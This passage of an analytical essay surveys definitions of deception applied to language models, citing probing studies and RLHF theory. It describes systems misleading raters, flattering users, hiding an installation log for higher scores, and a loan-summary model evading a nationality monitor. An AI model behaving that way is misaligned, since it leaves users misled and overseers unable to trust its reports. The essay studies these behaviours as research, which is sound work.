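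The test gave the wrong result in another of Ward and colleagues' examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The usual way to "guarantee" an outcome for a chatbot is to state in the prompt that it is guaranteed, and that can change the answer for other reasons. The examples were also single exchanges, none of which involved deception, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often GPT-4 has such intentions.

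A pretrained model might repeat the myth about the anxiety supplement. The pretraining loss has no term for the user's belief, so a truthful answer would score no better or worse if the user were certain to believe the myth whatever the model wrote. Under this test, the model in principle has no intention to mislead. A prompt saying that the user already believes in the supplement might well change the output in practice, though, because people write different things after such a sentence.

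Under the behavioural test for belief, copying a falsehood also tends to count as an honest mistake. If a model repeats the myth by default but drops it after reading a clinical trial that found no benefit, then by this test it believed the myth, because it acted as though the myth were true and would have acted differently otherwise.

### Beliefs and desires for simpler systems

Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* keeps the structure of the traditional definition but requires less than human belief and desire. Generalised beliefs and desires are states that jointly cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. The two must be separable, so that a change in either can change the behaviour. They must also have this role because of design, training or some other selection process.

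A thermostat barely qualifies, because its reading and its target temperature vary independently and together determine whether the heating comes on. An animal's warning call doesn't qualify if the sight of a predator always triggers the same call.

On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if:

1. its behaviour causes them to believe something false, or prevents them from learning the truth;
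2. it has a generalised belief that the claim is false;
3. the behaviour results from a generalised desire that they believe the claim, together with a generalised belief that the behaviour will make them believe it.

Thormann's main example of a mistake is about emoji. There is no seahorse emoji in Unicode, the standard set of characters that computers use, but people on several internet forums have claimed that there is. Suppose a model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, in the same way that it represents Paris as the capital of France. A user asks about the emoji, and the model confirms that it exists and links to a forum post, so the user goes on believing in it. The model has misled the user, but it has not strategically deceived them, because its answer agrees with its own generalised belief. (Thormann also uses the example against definitions that look only at behaviour.)

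The verdict seems right for the case Thormann describes, but Thormann assumes that the model represents the myth as true. A model might instead repeat a myth that it represents as false.

### Does the model represent the truth while stating the myth?

When a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. To look for beliefs in them, researchers run the model on statements known to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones using only the activations. If the probe also works on new topics, the activations contain something that correlates with truth.

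The most relevant results for copied myths come from TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes, which use a model's activations, with methods that use only its output, such as the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on TruthfulQA, and the output methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64. The difference largely disappeared on ordinary questions. It seems that a model can output a misconception with high confidence while its activations still distinguish the misconception from the truth.

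Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give reasons to doubt this apparent evidence that a model knows its output is false. Following an earlier study, they built probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training on some negated sentences about companies raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53% and 60%, so the probes were not detecting truth in general.

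Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data wouldn't fully solve the problem. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled sentences, which could be "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks" rather than truth alone. Most facts are also commonly believed, but a popular myth is commonly believed and false. The TruthfulQA probes must have picked up something other than popularity, or they would have classified the myths as true. But they may have learned what misconceptions typically sound like rather than what the model itself believes.

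Some researchers think models encode something closer to majority opinion than to truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) characterises the "truth" found in pretrained models as consistency with most of the training examples. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. If so, a false answer that the model recalls in the same way as a fact would produce similar internal signals, and a copied myth is presumably such an answer.

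If the majority view is right, whether the model is deceiving depends on how common the myth was in its training passages. In the earlier example, only 30% of the passages repeated the myth about the supplement. The model would then encode the truth, and would state the myth in 30% of its answers only because the program that picks each word draws at random from the model's probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating such an unlucky draw as something the model preferred. If 96% of the passages had repeated the myth, the model would encode it as true, as in the seahorse case.

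A real gap between a model's activations and its answers is also common where nobody would suspect deceit. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B almost perfectly separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones (98.2% on a scale where 50% is guessing), while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes models that rank the right answer above every wrong one and still fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model always answered "yes" when asked whether a conclusion followed, although its scores for "yes" and "no" contained a good deal of information about which conclusions were valid.

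Information in a model's activations is a poor candidate for a belief unless the model uses it to produce its answers. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with the story of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't use them when he buys stocks.

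A liar uses the truth to work out what to deny. Thormann describes an experiment by Yang, Sun and Buzsaki (2024) that found something like this in models instructed to lie. In the models' last layers, the patterns for true and false statements swapped places, and when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from honest runs, the models answered honestly. But a model that copies a myth merely because the words are likely may contain a representation of the truth that has no effect on its answer.

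### Whose intention could it be?

If a pretrained model does not intend to mislead, someone involved might. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script.

When a model repeats a myth, the obvious candidate for the deceiver is the human who wrote it. Many people who write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis believe it, so the model is passing on their mistake. But some authors lie, and someone who invents a medical hoax to fool whoever reads it may also deceive a chatbot's users without knowing they exist. In that case the hoaxer is the deceiver, and the model is more like a newspaper that reprinted the story in good faith.

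The speaker might also be a character that the model simulates. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting text can infer the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what the model writes. A model continuing a con man's sales pitch would therefore represent an intention to deceive. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung) discusses an example from Murray Shanahan and colleagues in which someone prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth. On Shanahan's view, the deceptive intention belongs to the salesman the model is playing, just as Hamlet's beliefs don't belong to the actor.

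Attributing intentions to a character the model plays doesn't turn ordinary copying into deception. A character who warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis usually believes it, so even the character doesn't meet the condition that a deceiver must disbelieve the claim. When the character is a con man, the buyer can lose money whether or not the intention to deceive was the model's own.

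That leaves the developer as the possible deceiver. Developers know that their models will repeat some myths, but they can foresee this without intending it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would burn the garage down even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. (Lawyers sometimes use the term *indirect intent* for such near-certain side effects.) A developer who releases a useful but imperfect model is in a similar position. But a developer who instructs a chatbot to tell customers that a worthless supplement works is using the chatbot to deceive them.

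### Reflexes and tactics

Training on ratings brings people's reactions into the objective, so it's natural to think that it produces an intention to mislead. But training can reward a behaviour for its effect on people without giving the model any representation of that effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986, and distinguish three levels:

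- *Passive deception*: a body or signal misleads without the animal doing anything, as when a stick insect looks like a twig.
- *Conditioned deception*: the animal responds to a cue in a way that misleads others, but what they believe plays no part in guiding the response. An opossum that plays dead when threatened does this by instinct.
- *Tactical deception*: the deceiver acts because of the effect it expects to have on another's mind, like a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold.

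An animal can also learn misleading behaviour through conditioning, without intending to cause a false belief. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not taking the owner's beliefs into account.

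The traditional definition covers only tactical deception. The opossum and the dog may satisfy the result condition, but they don't intend to cause a belief.

Smith and colleagues suspect that much of what models learn from imperfect scoring is conditioned. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded decisions that favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. They take the same view of models that learn to look convincing to an automated rater.

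The simulated robot hand is an even clearer case, because there is no reason to think its control program represented the people watching, let alone their beliefs.

The shop chatbot is harder to classify. After training on ratings, it often claimed features that a product lacked but rarely failed to mention those it had. Shkolnikov recommends checking for this asymmetry, because a model that favours falsehoods only when they bring an advantage is not just unreliable. But a habit of saying that the product has whatever the customer wants would produce the same figures. The chatbots that encouraged harmful habits only in vulnerable users were more selective, though they too could have been responding to cues in the users' descriptions, as the opossum responds to a threat.

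Thormann reaches a similar conclusion about sycophancy. It may arise simply because contradicting users leads to bad ratings, in which case the model has no desire for the user to believe anything in particular. Thormann also suggests that a chatbot trained to satisfy people might acquire the false general belief that each of their ideas is genius. Its flattery would then be sincere and would not meet the disbelief condition.

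To show that a model's flattery is tactical, researchers would need evidence that the model represents what the user will come to believe and chooses its answer on that basis. A probe for false statements isn't enough, because some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Thormann proposes looking for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief, then disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at misleading.

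Some evidence suggests that language models have the necessary abilities. Thormann cites work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang in which probes could identify what a story character believed, separately from what was true. Shkolnikov reports that in two families of openly available models, changing what the recipient knew could change how strongly a model favoured a misleading answer. These results make tactical deception by a language model plausible, but they don't establish that training on ratings produced it in the chatbots described earlier.

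### Indifference to the truth

Some philosophers think both "mistake" and "deception" are the wrong words. In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves his purpose. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this distinction to chatbots in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They call bullshit "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since its makers designed it to produce convincing text.

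This fits the pretraining objective well, but an objective that ignores truth can still produce a system that tracks it. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point against the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict words. Tracking truth may help a model predict what people will write, just as accurate beliefs about where food is help animals survive and reproduce, which is what evolution selects for. Whether a particular model tracks truth is an empirical question.

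The label "indifferent" may suit models trained on ratings better than models that copy human falsehoods. If a model represents the seahorse emoji as real and says so, its answer depends on what it represents as true, so the label describes it poorly. The label fits the shop chatbot better, because training on ratings weakened the connection between its internal estimates and its claims.

Bullshitting also doesn't rule out deceiving. Michael neither knows nor cares whether the bridge is safe, but on the weaker disbelief condition he still deceives Gertrude, because he intends to convince her. That intention distinguishes him from a chatbot that happens to produce a convincing falsehood. So calling the chatbot's output bullshit doesn't settle whether the chatbot deceives anyone.

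### Can a language model believe or intend anything?

All of this would be irrelevant if language models couldn't have beliefs or intentions. The main argument that they can comes from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way to explain and predict what the system does. As Thormann recounts, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that people routinely describe chatbots as understanding a question or acknowledging a mistake, and that descriptions avoiding such language are awkward. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that beliefs and desires can explain what a model does better than word prediction and the numbers inside the network can. People also explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons.

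Goldstein and Lederman also acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that models are unstable in ways that are hard to reconcile with having beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues found that after they told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself. If one sentence can do that, it's unclear what it means to say that a model believes a myth is false while telling a user it is true.

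Goals are harder still to identify. When observers know an animal's drives, such as hunger or fear, they can work out what it believes from its actions. With a language model, they know neither the beliefs nor the goals, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A model trained to get high ratings may not have high ratings as a goal. Smith and colleagues compare such training objectives to reproductive fitness, which shaped every animal's behaviour without being something that animals think about. People expose a liar by finding actions that contradict the words, but a chatbot that only talks provides no other actions to compare. Models that run programs and use tools provide better evidence, because what they do can contradict what they say.

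These are strong reasons to be cautious about any particular claim that a model is deceiving. They give weaker support to the claim that no model could ever deceive, because the causal test and Thormann's definition both require much less than a human mind.

### The verdict on copying and ratings

A model that copies a myth, with no other influence on its answer, does not deceive under the traditional definition. Probing studies can't change this conclusion by themselves. If the model represents the myth as true, it is mistaken. If it represents the truth and states the myth anyway, it may be lying according to philosophers who count any assertion the speaker doesn't believe as a lie, but it still isn't trying to make anyone believe the myth. Whether the model deceives depends on whether the expected effect on the reader's beliefs helped determine its answer, and pretraining alone gives no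 reason to think it did. A model that simulates a con man may be an exception, though most copied myths don't involve one.

When a model misleads users because training rewarded answers that raters approved of, it is deceiving them if it represents the belief they are likely to form, takes that belief to be false (or at least doesn't take it to be true), and chooses the answer in order to produce that belief. If training left only a habit of saying what raters liked, the model is like the dog at the door, and the intent-based definition doesn't apply even if the model misleads thousands of people. A habit is the simpler explanation for the chatbots tested so far, and nobody has yet looked inside them for a representation of the user's belief that would show otherwise.

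## Deception as misleading that serves the sender

If the shop chatbot only has a habit of claiming whatever features customers want, it deceives nobody on the traditional definition, but the customer still goes home with the wrong television. Many AI researchers therefore define deception without intentions and call their definitions "functional". Unfortunately, they use the word in different senses:

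- Kenton and colleagues take it from Marc Hauser, who studied animal communication and contrasted functional deception with intentional deception. They mean that the sender needs no beliefs or intentions.
- Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also leave intentions out, but they build in a benefit. The false belief has to lead to an outcome that fits the system's objectives.
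- Some papers even apply the word to Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires an intention. Here it refers to *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of.

Biologists also use "function" to mean the effect that explains why a trait exists, so calling a definition of deception functional doesn't settle what deceiving requires beyond a false belief.

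### The effect on the listener

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception solely by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from what they would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, meaning that they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and had enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that the listener reasons well, so researchers could in principle put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

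Suppose a user gives the anxiety supplement a 40% chance of working, and would settle on 10% after reading the published trials. If a chatbot repeats the myth and raises the user's estimate to 80%, its statement is deceptive because the estimate is now 70 points off instead of 30. Overselling something that works can be deceptive too. If another user gives exercise a 40% chance of helping, would settle on 60% after reading the trials, and leaves the conversation at 95%, the estimate has moved in the right direction but is now 35 points off instead of 20.

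Tarsney leaves mental states out partly because researchers disagree about whether AI systems have any, and would struggle to identify particular ones even if they agreed. The intentions of the people involved can't always be used instead. A political campaign might send voters thousands of AI-written messages without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. But Tarsney's main concern is harm. A system that can persuade people to buy a dangerous product is a threat regardless of its mental states.

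The definition is also deliberately stricter than the standards people apply to one another. Society copes when a car maker advertises its safety award and leaves out a rival's more credible one. But an AI system could mislead millions of people this way at once, with a message tailored to each.

Tarsney compares a listener's beliefs with what the listener would endorse, not with the truth, to rule out well-meant manipulation. If the standard were rational belief, a chatbot could hide a vaccine's side effects from someone likely to overreact to them and still count as honest. But Tarsney's standard has the odd consequence that a true statement would be deceptive if it weakened a committed conspiracy theorist's belief in a theory they would still endorse after reading everything.

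Copied falsehoods and misleading statements selected for approval both usually meet Tarsney's definition of deception, which doesn't depend on where a statement came from. Both have exceptions. Repeating a myth to someone already certain of it doesn't count, because it can't strengthen the belief, and neither does repeating an error that all the available evidence supports. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* uses "deception" about as broadly, grouping fabricated citations with sycophancy and deliberate strategy because all of them induce false beliefs.

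Thormann objects that honest mistakes also meet Tarsney's definition. In Thormann's example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. She tells John to hurry or they will be late for their Tuesday seminar. He doubts her until she shows him the phone. Mary has moved John away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information, but she was only mistaken.

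One can reply that a standard for managing risk doesn't have to depend on blame. Tarsney proposes a rule for AI-generated statements, and John would be just as late for his Monday appointments if Mary had lied. Thormann accepts that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever its internal workings, but argues that a narrower definition predicts the danger better. A system that tracks what its listeners believe can adapt its story to each of them, so it is more likely to mislead people in new situations.

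Both points seem right, but they concern different uses of the word. Tarsney's definition suits a regulator deciding which statements need a correction, but it fails the error condition. A developer who learns only that a chatbot is "deceptive" in this sense doesn't know whether to clean up the training text or change how raters score answers.

Applying this definition directly would also require an evaluator to measure people's beliefs before they read a model's answers, after they read them, and again after they had studied the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model and suggests training other AI systems to do most of the checking.

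### An outcome other than the truth

Park and colleagues also require that the system cause false beliefs systematically, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Their 2023 preprint lists imitation as one of four kinds of deception in general-purpose models. The others are strategic deception, sycophancy and *unfaithful reasoning*, in which a model's explanation does not match how it reached its answer.

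The preprint by Park and colleagues describes systems that try to "win games, please users, or imitate text". When they published the paper in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, they replaced "imitate text" with "achieve other strategic goals". But their section on risks still warns that "imitative deception" could entrench common misconceptions as people come to use chatbots as encyclopedias. They also add that "systematic" is a subjective term and that they use the definition more as a guide than as a strict standard.

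Whether copying meets the definition depends on how strictly one reads "as a means to". On a strict reading, the false belief must help bring about the outcome. The outcome of pretraining is accurate prediction of text, which doesn't depend on what readers believe, so on this reading copying isn't deception.

On a looser reading, a system deceives if it was optimised for something other than truth and regularly leaves people with false beliefs. Park and colleagues come closer to this reading in the preprint's appendix, where they say that the system need not have the goal of producing false beliefs, as long as those beliefs are systematically related to some outcome involved in its training or functioning. Copying human falsehoods then counts as deception, but this brings back the earlier problem that everything a pretrained model writes, true or false, comes from its being optimised for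 prediction.

The strict reading still covers the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. The system earned its reward because raters falsely believed that the hand had grasped the ball, though Park and colleagues note that the system was not explicitly aware of the raters. The reading does not cover an answer that a rater knows is false but approves for its supportive tone, because that approval doesn't depend on a false belief. Users may later believe the answer, but misleading them did not earn the approval.

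### Benefit from the receiver's response

Biologists have a similar problem with animals, whose intentions are as hard to establish as a chatbot's. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions, which Kenton and colleagues adapt to AI:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
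3. X is not the case.

Some female fireflies, for example, imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach. The male registers a flash (Y) and approaches, which would be appropriate if the flash meant that a mate was waiting (X). There is no mate, and his approach benefits the predator.

Kenton and colleagues make one change, allowing Y to include withholding a signal. Searcy and Nowicki left silence out because biologists don't generally expect animals to cooperate when they are fighting or choosing mates. People want an AI assistant to cooperate with them, so a chatbot that keeps quiet about a product's fault can be deceiving them.

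These conditions don't require harm to the receiver, so a white lie can be deceptive. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether an AI system's statements are true even when a false one would benefit the user.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. He counts misinformation as deception only when the sender sends it systematically and benefits in a way that harms the receiver.

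Suppose that a supplement might be effective, useless or harmful, each with probability one third, and that it is in fact useless. A seller truthfully reports that it is harmless, which raises the probability of each of the other two possibilities to one half. The buyer is now closer to the truth, but the report is misinformation because it also made "effective" more probable. If sellers do this regularly and profit while buyers waste their money, the sellers are deceiving the buyers on Skyrms's definition. That seems fair for a seller who is using a true statement to mislead, but the definition would also apply to one who was honestly trying to reassure buyers about safety.

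### Why lower loss is not enough

For an animal, a benefit is greater reproductive success, which is hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers choose an AI system's training objective and can measure it directly. They suggest that a benefit to the system could be lower loss or higher reward.

Copying a human myth is an error rather than deception on Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires the sender's benefit to come from the receiver's response. Copying human text, myths included, lowers the pretraining loss, but pretraining has no receiver, because nobody reads the model's version of the myth, believes it or acts on it. By the time a user does, pretraining is over and the user's reaction can't change the loss.

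The training program is not misled when the model reproduces a myth, even if the program counts as a receiver because it adjusts the model's parameters in response to the output. It uses the output only as a prediction of how a passage continues, and that prediction can be accurate even though the myth is false.

A rating, by contrast, is a response that can bring a benefit. The table applies the conditions to four cases.

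| Case | What the receiver registers (Y) | What it would mean (X) | Does a response based on X benefit the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied myth | "The supplement works" | The supplement works | No, the reader's response has no effect on the loss |
| Robot hand in training | A hand that seems to hold the ball | The hand has grasped the ball | Yes, the rater prefers the clip |
| Shop chatbot in training | "This television has 8K" | The television has 8K | Yes, the simulated customer gives a high rating |
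| Agreement that a rater knows is mistaken | "You're right, the supplement works" | The supplement works | No, the approval doesn't depend on X |

In all four cases X is false, but only the robot hand and the shop chatbot meet every condition. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* reports a similar result for language models. When evaluators with a systematic bias scored the answers, the models learned falsehoods targeted at that bias, even though the training objective seemed harmless.

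The definition works poorly once training ends. Suppose a company stops adjusting the shop chatbot and uses it in a real shop that collects no ratings. The chatbot makes the same false claim about 8K, and a customer believes it and buys the television. The purchase doesn't raise any reward. Taken literally, the definition implies that the chatbot deceived the simulated customers in training but is merely making errors with real ones. The same applies to the real people in Liang and colleagues' experiment, whose ratings were not used for training.

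As an alternative, Kenton and colleagues suggest inferring the system's objective from how it behaves in situations unlike its training. If the chatbot behaves as though it is pursuing sales, a sale benefits it whether or not anyone records a reward. Tarsney considers the training objective too narrow a measure of benefit and the inferred objective nearly as hard to establish as a preference.

### Goals and profitable mistakes

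Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, accepts the need to identify goals but requires very little for a system to have one. To be capable of deception, a system must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. As Thormann explains, Dung counts a system as having a goal if attributing one helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The misleading behaviour must also occur because the false beliefs further that goal.

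Simple copying doesn't meet this condition, because the model would repeat the myth whatever its readers came to believe. The chatbot in the real shop may well meet it, if assuming that it is trying to please customers helps predict what it will claim. Dung then describes five ways in which systems that meet the minimum can differ: their skill, their capacity to learn, their inclination to deceive, their awareness of their situation and how explicit their deception is. An opossum and a con man, for example, can both be capable of deception but differ widely in these respects.

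However, Mary also meets Dung's condition. She shows John her phone because she wants him to believe her and stop laughing, and his false belief serves that goal. Thormann makes the same point about the model that wrongly represents the seahorse emoji as real. If the model aims to satisfy users and links to a forum post because convincing them helps, it meets the condition even though its answer matches its own representation of the facts. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to whether it is deceiving than whether the false belief it causes serves its goals.

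The same difficulty arises with Mary as with Dung. John's response benefits her, so she also meets the conditions that Kenton and colleagues use. A benefit condition distinguishes deception from mistakes that bring the sender nothing, but not from mistakes that benefit the sender.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by bringing the sender's belief back in. On their definition, a signal is deceptive if:

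1. the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, which may be indirect or long-term;
2. the action is rational given what the receiver now believes;
3. that belief conflicts with what the sender believes, even if it happens to be true.

Mary isn't deceiving John on this definition, because he ends up believing what she believes. A model that represents a myth as true is not deceiving anyone by repeating it either. But Chen and colleagues say that their definition applies "regardless of mental-state analogues", and it is hard to see how anyone could check the third condition without first deciding what the model believes. That condition also allows the induced belief to be true, which is inconsistent with their description elsewhere in the survey of deception as inducing false beliefs.

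Chen and colleagues' tests for separating deception from hallucination are easier to use. They accept that a fabricated reference may impress a user and earn good feedback by luck. They treat a falsehood as deceptive if the system produces it more often when it benefits the system more, if it recurs reliably in similar situations, and if experiments show that it changes receivers' beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the system.

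A model can reliably repeat a myth copied from its training text, and people may act on it. But how often the model repeats the myth depends on how common it is in that text, not on what the model gains, so the myth fails the test of usefulness. The shop chatbot comes closer to passing, because how often it made false claims depended on whether the ratings rewarded them.

### When users decide which model stays

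Chen and colleagues also describe how careless falsehoods could come to benefit the model that produces them. A model's indifference to truth might make its answers more engaging, and usage figures might influence whether a company keeps the model in service. They write that such a pattern "exhibits the functional characteristics of deception". If they are right, a copied falsehood could become deceptive without any training on ratings.

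Suppose a company pretrains two models on slightly different text. Model A repeats the myth about the supplement and Model B doesn't. The company tests both on the public and keeps Model A because more of its users come back. Users' reactions had no effect on pretraining, but they determined which model the company kept.

Whether the myth benefited Model A depends on why people came back. If they came back because Model A was faster, the myth was irrelevant. If they came back because they thought it had found them a remedy, that response would have been appropriate if the supplement worked, but it doesn't. The company could find out which reason was right by telling a random half of Model A's users about the clinical trials. If those users then came back no more often than Model B's, the false belief caused Model A's advantage.

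Kenton and colleagues mainly propose measuring benefit by lower loss or higher reward, so remaining in service would not count as a benefit under that measure. It would count under Chen and colleagues' broader idea of an indirect, long-term gain, although their third condition would still exclude a model that represented the myth as true.

The broader idea needs limits, because almost any confident error might impress a user and make them more likely to return. If every potential gain counted, nearly all errors would be candidates for deception. It is more reasonable to require evidence that users' false beliefs influenced the company's choice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that user preferences can influence such choices, but not that users preferred the model because it had misled them.

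### A formal version for ratings

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of how ratings can reward misleading behaviour when raters see only part of what a system does. Raters form a belief about what happened and score the system on that basis. For each policy, the account uses four quantities:

- J is the policy's true average value.
- J_obs is its average value as the raters judge it.
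- E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate it, counting zero when they don't.
- E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it, also counting zero when they don't.

Therefore, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. Ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs because its only training signal is the raters' judgement.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if raters both overestimate it more (higher E⁺) and rate it more highly (higher J_obs). *Overjustification* is a different problem, in which a system sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible. A policy shows it relative to another if both its E⁻ and its true value J are lower.

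Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can go wrong in this setting only in these two ways, assuming that what happened fully determines what the raters see. If the policy that looks best to the raters is worse than the best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In the equation, a policy with a lower J can have a higher J_obs only if E⁺ − E⁻ is larger, which requires larger overestimates, smaller underestimates or both.

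Suppose an AI system has to install a program and succeeds 60% of the time. It can show the full log or hide it. A successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. Hiding the log reduces either value by 1 because the user loses a useful record. When raters see no log, they assume a 90% chance that the installation worked.

If the system shows the log, raters know what happened and value the outcome correctly, at 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it hides the log, the outcome is worth 9 after a success and −1 after a failure, which averages 5. But the raters value every outcome with a hidden log at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, so they underestimate each success by 1 and overestimate each failure by 9.

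| | Show the log | Hide the log |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 6 | 5 |
| Average overestimate, E⁺ | 0 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Average underestimate, E⁻ | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Value as raters judge it, J_obs | 6 | 8 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding the log, which is an example of deceptive inflation. If the raters knew that only 60% of installations worked, they would value a hidden log at 5, and RLHF would favour showing the log. They would still overrate failed installations when the log was hidden, but the system would gain nothing from that.

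This makes the benefit-based idea precise without mentioning what the system believes or intends. It also excludes copying, since pretraining has no raters whose judgement could be inflated. But it compares total scores, which don't show why a policy scored well. A third policy might install the program more reliably, with a true value of 7, while raters overestimate it by 0.5 on average. Its J_obs would be 7.5, so it would show deceptive inflation relative to the policy of showing the log, even though it would have outscored that policy without any overestimation.

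## Deception as behaviour selected because it misleads

The fourth family of definitions concerns why training favoured a policy, which Lang and colleagues' totals don't show. On these definitions, a behaviour is deceptive if it exists because it misled someone in the past.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring, and the noise was a side effect. On the *etiological* theory of function (from the Greek for "cause"), a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists, so the heart's function is to pump. Tools get their functions from their makers' intentions, so a screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever uses it.

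Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use this theory to define deception. They call a state, which can be a behaviour, a colour pattern or a remark, deceptive if:

1. its function is to misinform someone, or to stop them from learning something;
2. it does misinform them.

On this account, behaviour is deceptive if it was selected because it misleads. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator. Low-ranking monkeys also call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and gives the callers a chance at the food. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator also raises a false alarm, but it isn't deceiving the others, since honest alarm calls exist because they were right often enough. Similarly, a station clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong but not deceptive, because people put clocks in stations to tell the time.

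The case of Mary, whose phone showed the wrong date, is a problem for the benefit-based definitions but not for this one. Artiga and Paternotte hold that the intention behind a deliberate act determines its function. Mary showed John her phone to tell him what day it was, so the function of her act was not to mislead him.

### Why benefit and harm drop out

Most definitions of deception in biology require the sender to benefit, and many also require harm to the receiver. Without a condition of this kind, these definitions couldn't distinguish deception from error. Artiga and Paternotte can distinguish the two by function alone, and they argue that the usual conditions exclude genuine cases of deception.

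Human lies can benefit or harm the liar and the listener in any combination. A polite lie can suit both people. Artiga and Paternotte cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else much more. A gossip who spreads a false rumour and gets a bad reputation for it may harm everyone involved. With animals, the harms are often unknown. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it looks like deception, whether or not Nikkie lost anything by holding back.

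Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives others for the benefit of those deceived, so they invented examples. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, suggests a real one. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, purr when they feed their young, who learn to associate the call with food. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food to give. The fledglings come expecting food and end up further from the predator.

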